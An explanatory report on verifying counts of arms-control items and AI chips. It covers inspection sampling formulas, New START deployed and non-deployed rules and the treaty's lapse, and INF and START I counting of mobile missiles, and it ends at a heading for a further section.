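# Verifying counts of missiles, warheads and AI chips that move, sit in storage or cannot be inspected

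## What it takes to verify a count

Many arms-control agreements limit how many missiles, tanks or warheads each party may hold. Each party then needs verification, a way to check the other's total without taking its word for it. Nuclear safeguards, the inspections meant to keep civil uranium and plutonium out of weapons, raise the same problem. More recent proposals to track or limit AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI systems, raise it too. Verification is easy only when the things to be counted stay still in an open place.

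Suppose a treaty allows each side 1,000 items, and one side reports 1,000: 700 in a depot, 100 on trucks, and 200 in a building that foreign inspectors may not enter. The depot is the easiest to check, because an inspector can walk through it and count 700. The trucks will have moved before anyone reaches them, and a few may have parked in the depot that morning. Inspectors have only the owner's figure for the closed building.

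### What the parties have to settle beforehand

Before anyone counts, the parties have to agree on what to count, on a starting list, on categories, on places and on access.

An *accountable item* is an object that an agreement requires a party to declare and count. A good one is hard to do without and hard to hide. Safeguards track uranium and plutonium for roughly that reason. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and that the material is rare and gives off radiation. The US–Soviet treaties mostly counted the missiles and bombers that carry the weapons. AI chips can be counted in more than one unit. A plain tally treats an old processor and a new one alike, so a company could double its computing capacity while its chip count stayed flat. Analysts therefore often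 convert to *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

The *baseline declaration* is the first full list of accountable items and their locations, against which the parties record every later change. The more detailed the list, the easier it is to disprove if the owner lies. Baker points out that if Russia reports the number of intercontinental missiles at each base, a visit to a single base can prove the declaration false, whereas a rival would need to know about many bases to disprove a total.

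Most regimes then sort items by status. *Deployed* items are ready for use, and *non-deployed* items are in storage, repair, transit or testing, though each treaty defines these terms in its own way. The main limits in New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, applied to deployed items. They allowed 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). If a cap covers only deployed items, a party can lower its count by moving missiles into storage and raise it again by moving them back out.

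A *declared site* is a place that a party has listed as holding accountable items and that inspectors may visit under agreed rules. The 200 items in the closed building are on the list, but the building isn't a declared site because nobody may visit it. For exported goods, the usual form of access is a *post-shipment check*, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. Some proposals for AI chips would replace some visits with *location verification*, a technical test of where a working chip is, usually by timing its replies to servers at known places. This test can't locate a chip that is switched off, because the chip sends no reply.

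### Keeping the books

Once there is a baseline, much of the work is bookkeeping. For any site, over any period:

opening stock + arrivals − departures = closing stock

Arrivals include new production, and departures include destruction. If the depot opens the month with 700 items, receives 40 and sends out 60, it should close with 680, and an inspector who finds 671 has nine items to ask about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs nuclear safeguards, works on the same principle. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the IAEA (2022) uses "book inventory" for the calculated figure, which inspectors compare with a physical count. For separate, identifiable items the difference should be zero, and anything else calls for an investigation. (Powders and liquids are another matter, since every measurement of them carries some error.)

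Parties keep the records current between visits by sending each other *notifications*, formal messages that report a movement or a change of status within a set time.

Items that move between two sites can be missed or counted twice. Suppose 30 items leave depot A on 30 June and reach depot B on 2 July, and both depots close their books at midnight on 30 June. If A has already struck the items off and B has not yet entered them, they appear in neither closing stock. If A instead waits for B's receipt before striking them off, while B enters them as soon as A announces the shipment, both depots list them. Inspectors who visit the depots on different days can make the same mistakes. If they count A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and a convoy takes 30 items from A to B overnight, they count those items twice. If the convoy runs from B to A, they miss them.

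When the equation is added up over all sites, moves between sites should cancel, because each departure from one site is an arrival at another. The national total should then change only through production, destruction and trade across the border. For the moves to cancel at any given moment, items on the road need their own account, which grows when a convoy leaves and shrinks when it arrives. In a similar process called "transit matching", the IAEA pairs reported shipments with reported receipts and sends states the results twice a year.

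Honest parties can miss items or count them twice by accident. A cheat would want one error or the other, depending on the rule. Under a ceiling, a cheat has too many items and benefits when some are missed. Under safeguards or an export licence, a cheat has too few because some that should be on site have gone elsewhere, and counting others twice hides the shortage. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when a plant brings in material from another plant while inspectors are there. One remedy is to inspect both plants at the same time, or nearly so.

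Inspectors can also use the equation to estimate what the closed building holds without entering it, if they know what it held at the start and count everything that passes through the doors. *Portal monitoring* applies this idea to production by continuously watching the exits of a factory or site and counting everything that leaves. American and Soviet monitors lived beside missile plants on each other's territory and, as Baker describes, checked what came out without going in. The estimate will be wrong if the opening count is wrong. If the building held 260 items when the owner declared 200, the calculated stock will still be 60 too low after five years of faultless monitoring.

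### Existence, genuineness and completeness

Even well-kept records don't establish whether the listed items exist, whether any of them are dummies, or whether the owner holds others that aren't listed. People who say that inspectors have "verified" a count often mean that they have settled only one or two of these questions.

Inspectors can confirm that declared items exist by visiting the declared sites and looking. To confirm that the items are genuine, they have to measure them. Baker lists tape measures, scales and radiation detectors, as well as tipping cans of nuclear material to feel their weight. How precise the measurement must be depends on how much material has been removed. The IAEA distinguishes between items missing all or most of their declared material, items missing some of it, and items missing only a small fraction. Counting the containers detects none of these removals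 if the containers are all still there.

Checking the items on a list cannot show that the list is complete. *Undeclared stock* means items that exist but appear on no declaration. Suppose the owner of the 1,000 listed items keeps 200 more in a tunnel. Inspectors choose what to check from the list, so no check would land on one of the 200, even if they checked all 1,000. A well-organised cheat would get the same perfect result as an honest party. Visits do help a little, since inspectors may come across surplus items in a depot, but they are unlikely to reveal stock kept away from every declared site.

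In the IAEA's terms, a nuclear declaration can be correct without being complete. For years the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Discoveries in the early 1990s, above all in Iraq, led the agency to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model agreement with wider powers to look beyond declared facilities. Work on AI has adopted this distinction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of large-scale computing from ruling out undeclared ones. It divides the undeclared uses into unreported work in known data centres and work in data centres that nobody has reported.

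### How many items to check

Within the list, a full count is slow and seldom necessary. Suppose a fraction f of the listed items is missing. One random check lands on an item that is present with probability 1 − f. If the inspector makes n independent checks, the chance that every one of them lands on a present item is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing item is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

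Let all 1,000 items now stand in open storage, and let 20 be missing, so that f = 0.02. For a 95% chance of noticing, 0.98^n has to fall to 0.05. That gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, or 149 checks. (For small f, 3/f is a good quick estimate.)

This formula lets the inspector draw the same item twice, which a sensible inspector would avoid. Without repeats the problem becomes the textbook one of drawing balls from an urn and not putting them back, a comparison that *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) makes for inspections of satellites. With N items on the list and D missing, the exact probability is:

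P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses the same expression for audits of data. If 20 items out of 1,000 are missing, the expression lowers the number of checks required from 149 to 138.

Why 20, though? The inspector doesn't know how many items are missing, and has to decide how large a loss would matter. The IAEA builds this decision into its own formula:

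n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

β is the chance of missing the fraud that the agency will accept, and D is the number of items a cheat would have to empty to get a worrying amount. For plutonium the worrying amount is 8 kilograms, about what a bomb might take. In a store of 1,000 cans with 0.4 kilograms each, D comes to 20. With β at 0.05 the formula gives 140 checks, two more than the exact answer; it is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, note.

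Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing item among 1,000:

| Items missing | Repeats allowed | No repeats, exact | No repeats, IAEA formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 950 | 950 |
| 5 | 598 | 450 | 451 |
| 20 | 149 | 138 | 140 |
| 50 | 59 | 57 | 59 |

Checking a small random sample is usually enough to detect large-scale cheating, but it rarely detects the loss of a single item. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* gives the example of an audit in which each item has a 10% chance of selection. Such an audit picks up at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time.

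The number of checks depends more on f, the fraction of items missing, than on the length of the list. The same 149 checks serve for 10,000 items with 200 missing. But if 20 missing items are still too many when the list has grown to 10,000, f drops to 0.002 and the inspector needs nearly 1,500 checks. Lists of AI chips are far longer, so anyone designing a register of them has to choose whether to limit the fraction missing or the number missing.

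In practice, inspectorates often accept less than a 95% chance of detection. The IAEA's common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, which in the plutonium store would mean 12, 35 and 109 checks. If the cans stay empty, five separate visits with a 20% chance each give a 67% chance of discovery overall. The consequences of exposure may also deter a government from cheating even when detection is far from certain, though the IAEA describes deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.

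### What the sampling rule takes for granted

The rule holds only if the inspector chooses at random, nothing moves during the check, and the inspector can tell when an item is missing. A determined cheat will target the weakest of these conditions.

If the host can pick the items, or guess them in advance, 149 checks prove nothing. The draw also has to cover the whole list. In the opening example, 200 of the 1,000 items are in a closed building. If inspectors draw only from the other 800, the owner can assign all 20 losses to the closed building with no risk of detection. A partial solution is to let inspectors draw from the full list and count a refusal to show an item as a failed check. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* applies the same rule to records that an owner cannot open, and Baker and colleagues suggest that agreements could make refusal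 to cooperate itself a violation. This works only if the parties agree to it beforehand, and states with real secrets may not accept it.

A host with a day's warning can also truck in items to replace missing ones. Routine safeguards inspections normally require at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere. So the IAEA may also make some visits at short notice or unannounced. At fuel fabrication plants, it combines random, short-notice visits with "mailbox" declarations. The operator files its running figures almost as they arise, before it knows whether an inspector is coming, and can't change them afterwards.

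A seal joins the parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Together with cameras and repeat visits, seals preserve *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that an item already verified has not moved or changed, so inspectors can skip most of the remeasuring. Inspectors can also seal a room halfway through a count so that nobody can remove unchecked items or present checked ones again. They have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, because a cheat might cut through the back of the box. A broken seal does not prove theft, since someone may have broken it by accident, and the only way to find out is to measure the contents again.

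Inspectors may check a good dummy and not recognize it. If they recognize dummies only half the time, the effective value of f in the store falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and 149 checks give about a 78% chance of finding at least one dummy instead of 95%. Getting back to 95% takes 299 checks. A *unique identifier*, a number or mark that distinguishes one item from every other of its kind, makes substitution harder if it is hard to copy or transfer. Several US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties used missiles' serial numbers for this, according to Baker, while the IAEA puts more sophisticated marks on its seals.

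### Looking beyond the list

Identifiers also help verify that a count is complete. Once every legal item carries a registered mark, any item found without one is a violation, and nobody has to recount the national total to prove it. Rules that confine items to certain places work in a similar way, because a missile outside its permitted area is evidence on its own, though in both cases someone still has to see the item.

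States have relied first on *national technical means*, their own satellites and other remote sensors, which need no help from the other side. The earliest US–Soviet nuclear arms treaties had no other form of verification. Later treaties made satellite monitoring easier. Baker mentions bans on putting nets over mobile missiles, and displays in which the owner opened a roof so that the other side could look in from above. Spies, defectors and shipping documents reveal some of what satellites cannot detect. When these sources point to a particular building, some agreements allow a challenge inspection, which is a visit to almost any location, declared or not.

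According to Baker, the strongest nuclear verification systems, which combine such methods, have had no known major failures. That record is encouraging, but it includes very few known attempts at serious cheating and would not include violations that nobody found.

AI chips look harder in this respect. Baker and colleagues list satellite images only among the less robust supplements to their scheme. For both known and hidden data centres, they would use whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, but they rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

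## Deployed and non-deployed missiles under New START

The United States and Russia signed New START in April 2010 and brought it into force in February 2011. Under the treaty, they kept a shared count of their long-range nuclear weapons for twelve years and updated it as the weapons moved. The treaty covered land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. All of these spend time in workshops, depots or dry docks, so the treaty needed rules for weapons that were out of service but could return.

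### The three limits

The *New START Treaty* gave both countries seven years to come within three limits:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

A launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. A bomber needs no launcher, so the bomber itself counts toward both the 700 and the 800 limits. Both countries met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

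Under New START, inspectors count the reentry vehicles on a missile, the parts of its front end that survive the fall through the atmosphere. Each one counts as a warhead, even if it holds conventional explosive. The treaty does not count warheads in storage.

Under New START, a deployed bomber counts as one warhead, however many bombs it can carry. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a literal count would have been zero because neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day, although crews could load weapons stored on or near the air base. The negotiators chose one, and justified this low figure on the grounds that bombers are too slow to be good weapons for a surprise attack. Partly because of this rule, experts' estimate of each side's deployed warheads, about 1,700 according to Fox News' *No limits, no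 inspections* (2026), was higher than the treaty's limit of 1,550.

### When an item is deployed

The definitions are narrower than the everyday sense of the word:

- A deployed ICBM launcher contains an ICBM and is not a test launcher, a training launcher or a launcher at a space launch facility.
- A deployed SLBM launcher contains an SLBM, is on a submarine that has entered the water, and is not meant for testing or training.
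- A deployed ICBM or SLBM is one that sits in or on a deployed launcher.
- A deployed heavy bomber is any bomber equipped for nuclear weapons, except a test bomber or one at a repair or production facility.

Other accountable missiles, launchers and bombers are non-deployed. (Flat launch pads used for tests and space launches fall outside both categories.)

A missile's status depends on whether it is in a launcher, and a bomber's on where it is parked, regardless of whether the weapon works. A missile with a dead guidance system is still deployed while it sits in its silo, and a bomber with no engines is still deployed until it reaches a repair facility. The rule makes sense because a rival can check where a bomber is or whether a silo is empty far more easily than it can check whether either weapon would work.

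### Why empty launchers had a cap and spare missiles did not

In July 2009, the two presidents planned only two limits for the treaty, one on missiles and bombers and one on warheads. Negotiators later added the 800 limit to restrict "breakout", a sudden expansion beyond the treaty's limits.

If the treaty had limited only deployed items, a country could have kept 700 loaded silos, dug 300 more and left them empty, and stored 300 missiles nearby. It would have complied with the limit of 700, but in a crisis it could have loaded the empty silos and had 1,000 deployed missiles. Because the treaty also capped launchers and bombers at 800, deployed or not, a country that filled every launcher it owned would exceed the deployed limit by at most 100.

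The treaty did not limit spare missiles, probably because a missile can't be fired without a launcher, so the cap on launchers already limited how many missiles a country could have ready at once. Launchers are also easier to monitor, because silos don't move and submarines take years to build, while missile canisters in a warehouse look much alike. Both countries also need spares for testing. In 2024, the United States used up three Minuteman III missiles in test launches and two more in firings on the ground, according to the State Department's January 2025 *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*.

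This reasoning is weakest where a crew could fire a missile and then reload the launcher from storage. START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, capped some of the spare missiles for mobile launchers. New START still required spare missiles to carry identifiers, stay in permitted places and appear in the shared database.

### One missile from the factory to the silo and back

A solid-fuelled Russian ICBM that travels in a sealed launch canister became accountable under New START only when it first left the factory. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before the exit, giving the missile's type and identifier, the plant and the date. The notification went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices in the two capitals that handled such messages. This gave the United States time to prepare to look for the missile by satellite as it came out. New START had no resident monitors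 at factory gates, so the notification was the main check on new production.

Missile 4471 is non-deployed while it is on the road. The treaty allows it to move between facilities, but each trip may last no more than 30 days. Without that limit, a country could keep a missile "in transit" indefinitely, away from every site that inspectors may visit.

If the missile goes first to the maintenance facility of an ICBM base, it is still non-deployed, and Russia has five days to report the new location. Non-deployed missiles may also be kept at loading, repair, storage, production, and conversion or elimination facilities, at test ranges, and at space launch facilities. A missile kept anywhere else for long is evidence of a violation.

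Next, a crew lowers missile 4471 into an empty silo. The missile and the silo both become deployed, and Russia again has five days to report the change. In the database, the missile's identifier moves from the non-deployed list to the deployed list, which records the silo that holds it. American inspectors who visit the base may now choose this missile and count its reentry vehicles.

When a crew removes a missile from its silo, for maintenance or any other reason, both the missile and the silo become non-deployed, and notice is due within five days. The database can therefore legally be out of date for up to five days. This has little effect on inspections, because a base must give inspectors current figures when they arrive.

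If the repair takes a long time, missile 4471 may go to a storage facility. That trip must also end within 30 days, and Russia must report the new location within five days. Inspectors at the storage site can compare the numbers on the missiles with those in the database. Finding an unlisted number or two missiles numbered 4471 would be serious.

Meanwhile the crew may have put another missile, 4502, into the silo, which returns Russia's deployed total to its earlier level. An observer who saw only totals might conclude that the original missile, 4471, had gone back in, but the identifiers show that it still exists and is available as a spare. When it returns to a silo, the same notices follow in reverse order.

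Nobody can tell from the outside whether a canister holds a missile, so under the treaty it counts as holding one. The rule applies from the time the canister first leaves the plant where workers loaded it until somebody fires the missile or removes it for elimination. A country therefore can't lower its count by declaring that some stored canisters are empty. Crews store and move American missiles in stages, so the first stage counts as the whole missile.

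### A submarine in overhaul and a bomber under repair

Missile submarines periodically go into the shipyard for a long refuelling and overhaul. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, in *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), expected up to two American Trident submarines to be in overhaul at any time. The crew unloads the missiles before the work starts, which makes them non-deployed. The missiles then stop counting toward the limit of 700, and their warheads stop counting toward the limit of 1,550. The empty tubes become non-deployed launchers, which still count toward the limit of 800.

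Missiles unloaded from a submarine may go to a submarine base or to a loading, storage or repair facility. The owner reports the changes within five days, listing each missile's identifier and the submarine's name. The other side can later check that the missiles in storage are the ones it had recorded aboard.

A bomber becomes non-deployed when it arrives at a repair or production facility. It then stops counting toward the limit of 700, and its single warhead stops counting toward the limit of 1,550, but the bomber still counts toward the limit of 800. Non-deployed bombers other than test aircraft may be located only at repair or production facilities, so a country can't leave bombers at an ordinary air base and call them non-deployed. A country may have up to ten test bombers, which are kept at separate flight centres. It must report a bomber's change of status within five days, and must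 also report any visit of more than 24 hours away from the bomber's home base. Each bomber's identifier shows which aircraft has moved, so a country can't present one bomber in two places as two bombers.

To compare the effects on the three totals, suppose that every missile carries four warheads and that the submarine has 24 tubes, as Tridents did in 2010:

| Event | Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | Deployed warheads (limit 1,550) | Launchers and bombers (limit 800) |
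|---|---|---|---|
| New missile leaves the factory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crew loads it into an empty silo | +1 | +4 | 0 |
| Crew removes it for maintenance | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| It moves to storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crew puts it back in the silo | +1 | +4 | 0 |
| Submarine is unloaded for overhaul | −24 | −96 | 0 |
| Bomber enters a repair facility | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column changes only when a country builds, converts or eliminates launchers or bombers, so none of these events affects it. The total capped at 800 is therefore the steadiest of the three, while the deployed totals can rise and fall in an ordinary week.

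### How START I counted a missile that had left its launcher

START I avoided most of this movement through a legal fiction. It treated most ICBM launchers, and every SLBM launcher on a submarine, as containing a missile until the owner eliminated the launcher. If a crew removed an ICBM from its silo without replacing it, the missile still counted as being inside as long as it stayed at the base. An SLBM removed from its submarine still counted as being in its tube, even if it was in a storage bunker.

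The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation lists some of the results. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper missile, the empty silos continued to count as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four converted Trident submarines, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Identical SLBMs in the same bunker were counted differently, some as "deployed" and some as "non-deployed". If the bunker held 30 and a submarine had 24 empty tubes, 24 of the 30 were counted as if they were in the tubes, though nothing distinguished them from the other six.

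START I also assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. If that number was eight, each missile of that type counted as carrying eight warheads, even if its owner had removed four.

New START replaced both assumptions with actual counts. Every deployed missile now corresponded to one loaded launcher, and an empty silo was recorded as empty. The warhead total was the number of reentry vehicles on deployed missiles. This gave each side a more accurate picture of the other's forces and more credit for warheads it had removed.

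The greater accuracy required more paperwork. START I also required notices when data changed, but removing a missile for servicing did not change the deployed total. Under New START, every removal or installation changed that total and had to be reported. Overhauling a 24-tube submarine meant recording 24 missiles removed and, later, 24 installed.

The old assumption also let a rival work out the deployed total from the number of silos and tubes, which satellites can largely establish. And since removing a missile didn't lower the count, a country gained nothing by emptying silos shortly before a reporting date. Under New START, emptying silos did lower the deployed total, and the treaty relied on the 800 limit, the notices and the inspections to restrict the practice.

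### Inspections

New START provided for two kinds of inspection. Each country could make up to ten Type One and eight Type Two inspections a year.

In Type One inspections, inspectors visited ICBM bases, submarine bases and air bases to check the numbers and types of deployed and non-deployed weapons and the number of warheads on deployed missiles. At a missile base, the host first had to state how many reentry vehicles were on each deployed missile present. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, which the host could cover to hide their design. If the host described an object on the missile as a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear.

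Type Two inspections covered non-deployed items at sites such as storage and repair facilities. Inspectors could check the items' numbers, types and technical characteristics, and confirm that the inspected country had converted or eliminated the items it said it had. They could also return to sites the country had taken off its list to check that no one was using them for purposes the treaty banned.

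Inspectors had to announce when and where they would enter the country, but they named the base only after they arrived. Missiles, and vehicles or containers large enough to hide one, then could not leave the base until the inspectors were in place. Without this restriction, a base with too many missiles could have driven the surplus away while the inspectors were on their way. The restriction didn't cover anything that had left before it began, and a submarine on patrol could not be inspected until it returned to port.

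Ten Type One inspections a year were a small sample. If one missile in five carries more warheads than its owner declares, ten random checks have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one such missile. The chance falls to 40% if it is one missile in twenty, and to below 10% if it is one in a hundred. The inspections were therefore unlikely to expose an excess of five or ten warheads, though the risk of exposure may still have deterred small-scale cheating.

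### The last exchanged totals

Twice a year each side sent the other a full update of its data. The updates covered every listed item, but the treaty kept identifiers, coordinates and site plans out of public view, and outsiders saw mainly the totals. The last totals that both sides exchanged were for 1 September 2022. The figures usually quoted for that date, with the non-deployed items worked out by subtraction, are:

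| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | 659 | 540 |
| Deployed warheads (limit 1,550) | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers in total (limit 800) | 800 | 759 |
| Non-deployed launchers and bombers | 141 | 219 |

The subtraction works because each deployed missile has exactly one deployed launcher, and bombers appear in both totals. About 18% of the American launchers and bombers and 29% of the Russian ones were non-deployed. The non-deployed ones included empty silos and submarine tubes, as well as test launchers, which count as non-deployed even when they hold a missile.

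The two countries were constrained by different limits. The United States could not add a launcher or bomber without eliminating or converting an old one, but it could have loaded 41 of its empty launchers before reaching the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia could have deployed another 160 missiles or bombers under that limit, but it could have added only one more warhead. To load an empty silo with a four-warhead missile, it would have had to take at least three warheads off something else.

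### How the count decayed

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, so by September 2022 neither side had inspected a base for more than two years. The two sides kept exchanging data and notifications, so each still knew what the other claimed to have, but neither could check those claims on site.

In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argued that Russia couldn't admit American inspectors to its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia did not withdraw from the treaty, and it promised to stay within the limits. On 28 February it stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It withheld its own update for 1 March, and from 1 June it stopped sending notifications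 about its missiles and launchers.

The database then began to go out of date. It still showed that missile 4471 had been in a certain silo in February 2023, but not whether the missile had since gone to a depot, whether another had replaced it, or whether the factory had delivered ten more. Both sides still had the opening stock for the bookkeeping equation but no longer received data on arrivals and departures.

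According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, American analysts could still judge with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale in 2024. They thought that it had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of that time. The department therefore could not certify that Russia was complying, but it did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

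The warhead limit was the only one of the three on which the department recorded a compliance concern of this kind. The September 2022 figures help explain why. Russia was 160 below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers and 41 below the limit on launchers, but only one below the limit on warheads. Warheads are also the hardest of the three to count by satellite, because a new silo is visible from above but an extra reentry vehicle is hidden under the nose cone of a missile inside the silo. Satellites could still rule out a large build-up, but they couldn't show whether the total was 1,545 or 1,560.

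Status changes made the problem worse. When a Russian submarine went into long-term maintenance, the warheads on its missiles no longer counted as deployed, and Washington had learned of this through the notices. Without them, analysts had to track changes in the total by outside observation, with no new declaration as a baseline.

The State Department conceded that even if Russia had resumed inspections, data exchanges and notifications, some doubt would have remained about its exact number of warheads. Ten checks a year would seldom have exposed an excess of a few warheads. But Russia would have had to declare a figure and risk inspectors disproving it.

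### What has replaced the treaty

New START had a ten-year term, which the parties extended in 2021 by the maximum five years. It expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not accept the offer and said he wanted a new agreement that would include China. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He cited China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty didn't cover.

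Russian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi that week and agreed that new talks should begin soon, the Kremlin told reporters (*Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, asked about an informal arrangement to observe the limits for six months, said that any extension would have to be formal, but no formal extension followed. In August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

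On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date, and announced no arms-control talks. China has long refused three-way negotiations on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

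Nothing has replaced New START as of late 2026. No agreed limit applies to American or Russian long-range weapons, and neither country has a right to inspect the other's bases or receive its data. Both still have satellites, but the treaty's ban on hiding weapons from satellites has lapsed, and so have the 48-hour warnings that each side used to decide when to look. If the two governments negotiate a successor, they will need a new baseline declaration, because Russia has not updated the old database since February 2023.

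## Road-mobile missiles under the INF Treaty and START I

Satellites can count missile silos because a silo takes months to dig and never moves. A road-mobile missile travels on a heavy truck that also launches it. If a satellite photographs nine of these trucks at a garrison on Monday and nine in a forest 80 kilometres away on Thursday, analysts can't tell whether the country has nine or eighteen. Photographing every truck at the same moment would give the count, but trees, clouds and garage roofs block the view, and crews hide the trucks. Countries put missiles on trucks mainly so that an attacker can't find them and destroy them in a surprise strike.

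The first US–Soviet agreements avoided the problem of counting missiles that could be moved or hidden by counting what satellites could see. The interim agreement of 1972, part of SALT I, froze the number of fixed land-based launchers and limited the number of missile launch tubes on submarines. It left out mobile land-based launchers, and it did not count the missiles themselves because satellites could not see into silos or warehouses. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, explain that such limits worked because silos, bombers and missile submarines are hard to hide. By 1989, however, the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles on trucks, which were easier to hide.

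### The INF Treaty: counting down to zero

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that each side could keep intermediate-range missiles carrying up to 100 warheads, with none in Europe, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which they signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the two countries three years from June 1988 to destroy the ones they had.

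Each side first had to say what it owned. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) gives these totals for 1 November 1987:

| Missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range, non-deployed | 260 | 356 |
| Shorter-range, deployed | 0 | 387 |
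| Shorter-range, non-deployed | 178 | 539 |
| Total | 867 | 1,752 |

About half of each arsenal was non-deployed, so a treaty that covered only deployed missiles would have missed the other half.

The INF Treaty defined "deployed" differently from New START. An intermediate-range missile counted as deployed whenever it was inside a deployment area, a mapped zone around one or more bases, whether or not it was on a launcher. The United States therefore listed 40 deployed Pershing II missiles, including four spares, and 36 launchers at its base in Schwäbisch Gmünd, West Germany. The Soviet Union listed the coordinates of each base for the SS-20, its main missile under the treaty. Most of these bases had nine missiles and nine launchers, and some had six of each.

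The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) allowed an intermediate-range missile to be only in a deployment area, at a listed support facility such as a depot or repair shop, or in transit. A trip had to end within 25 days, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours after it ended. The report included the number of missiles, the means of transport, the times and places of departure and arrival, and the missiles' position at least once every four days along the way.

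The other side could wait 27 days to learn that a missile had moved. By then the report was too old to help it attack the convoy, but analysts could still check the report against old satellite photographs. If a photograph showed a missile on a railway siding on 10 May and no report placed one there, that would have been evidence of a violation. Missiles also could not be carried on their launchers outside a deployment area, except for certain repairs or to be destroyed by firing, so a loaded launch truck on a distant road was suspicious even if its move had been reported.

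These rules mattered mainly while the numbers were falling. Checking became simpler once the numbers reached zero, and Fetter and Garwin give two reasons. A single sighting of a banned missile is clear evidence of a violation, and a ban also ends the training, testing and repair that could serve as cover for hidden missiles. The Reykjavik ceiling would have been much harder to check. An SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have kept 33 of these missiles. One SS-20 on a road in Siberia would have been legal, so analysts would have had to find 34 at about the same time to prove a violation.

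The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That is 73 more than the November 1987 totals, probably in part because those totals left out types that had been flight-tested but never deployed. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

Even under a ban, the two sides have to agree on which missiles are banned. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) covers the dispute that ended the INF Treaty. The United States concluded that a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, broke the treaty. Russia eventually acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly far enough to fall under the ban, and nobody could determine its range by looking at it.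 The United States withdrew in August 2019.

### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25 at Votkinsk

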